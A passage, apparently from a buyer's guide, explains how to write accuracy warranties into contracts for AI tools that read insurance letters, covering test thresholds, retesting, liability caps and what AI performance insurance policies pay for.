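The threshold is 98.5%, below the advertised 99%, to allow for chance variation in the test score. If the contract required a score of 99%, a tool that was 99% accurate would fail about half the time. If errors cluster in bad letters, as they did in the insurer's earlier test, the standard error of the score is about 0.27 percentage points for a tool that is 99% accurate and 0.38 for one that is 98% accurate. At the 98.5% threshold, the 99% accurate tool fails about 3% of the time and the 98% accurate tool passes about 9% of the time. A larger test would reduce both risks.

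The limit on wrong sums insured works the same way. A tool that gets one in 500 wrong has about a 98% chance of staying within the limit, while a tool that gets one in 50 wrong has about a 1% chance.

Retesting raises a tool's chance of passing even if the tool has not improved. A 98% accurate tool has a 9% chance of passing on its first attempt, but about an 18% chance of passing at least once in two attempts with different letters. The contract should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the vendor to explain what it has changed. The vendor may reasonably ask to see the letters its tool got wrong. The insurer can show them, but should then replace them in the test set.

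Fee refunds don't cover the worst errors. Suppose the tool costs $3,000 a month and drops a zero from a sum insured, so that the insurer charges for $50,000 of cover but has to honour a policy for $500,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the insurer could recover at most $36,000 of the $450,000 difference, or 8%. The insurer should either get a higher cap for such errors or have a clerk check every sum insured.

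A vendor can have honest reasons to resist a warranty, since it can't control the quality of the letters and one large warranty claim could bankrupt a startup. It might offer to guarantee only typed letters, which may be acceptable if the insurer knows what share of its letters are handwritten. But if a vendor advertises 99% and won't accept even a small refund below 98.5%, the buyer should trust the advertisement less.

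A small firm may be unable to change the contract, but it can still ask the vendor to attach the accuracy claim to the order form, and it can choose a monthly subscription over an annual one. Being able to leave after a bad month may be worth more to the firm than a warranty it can't afford to enforce.

### What performance insurance covers

A vendor may also mention that its AI is insured. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for underperforming AI since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla began to offer policies through insurers at Lloyd's of London. These policies cover losses from AI errors, including hallucinations. According to the Financial Times, a single mistake wouldn't trigger a payment. The policy might pay if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

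Such a policy is some evidence of reliability, because the underwriter loses money if it misjudges the product. Suppose a policy costs $50,000 and pays $1 million if accuracy falls below 95%. An underwriter that priced this policy to make a profit must think the chance of a payout is below 5%. This supports the claim that the product is at least 95% accurate on the cases the policy specifies, but not a claim of 99%. The underwriter may also have had little data, or have accepted a likely loss to enter a new market.

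Other insurers are becoming less willing to cover the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A business that adopts an AI tool should check whether its policy now contains such an exclusion.

A buyer who hears that a product is insured should ask for the policy's threshold, limit and exclusions, and find out who measures the product's accuracy and who receives any payout. If the policy pays only the vendor, a customer who has signed away its claims against the vendor may get nothing from it.
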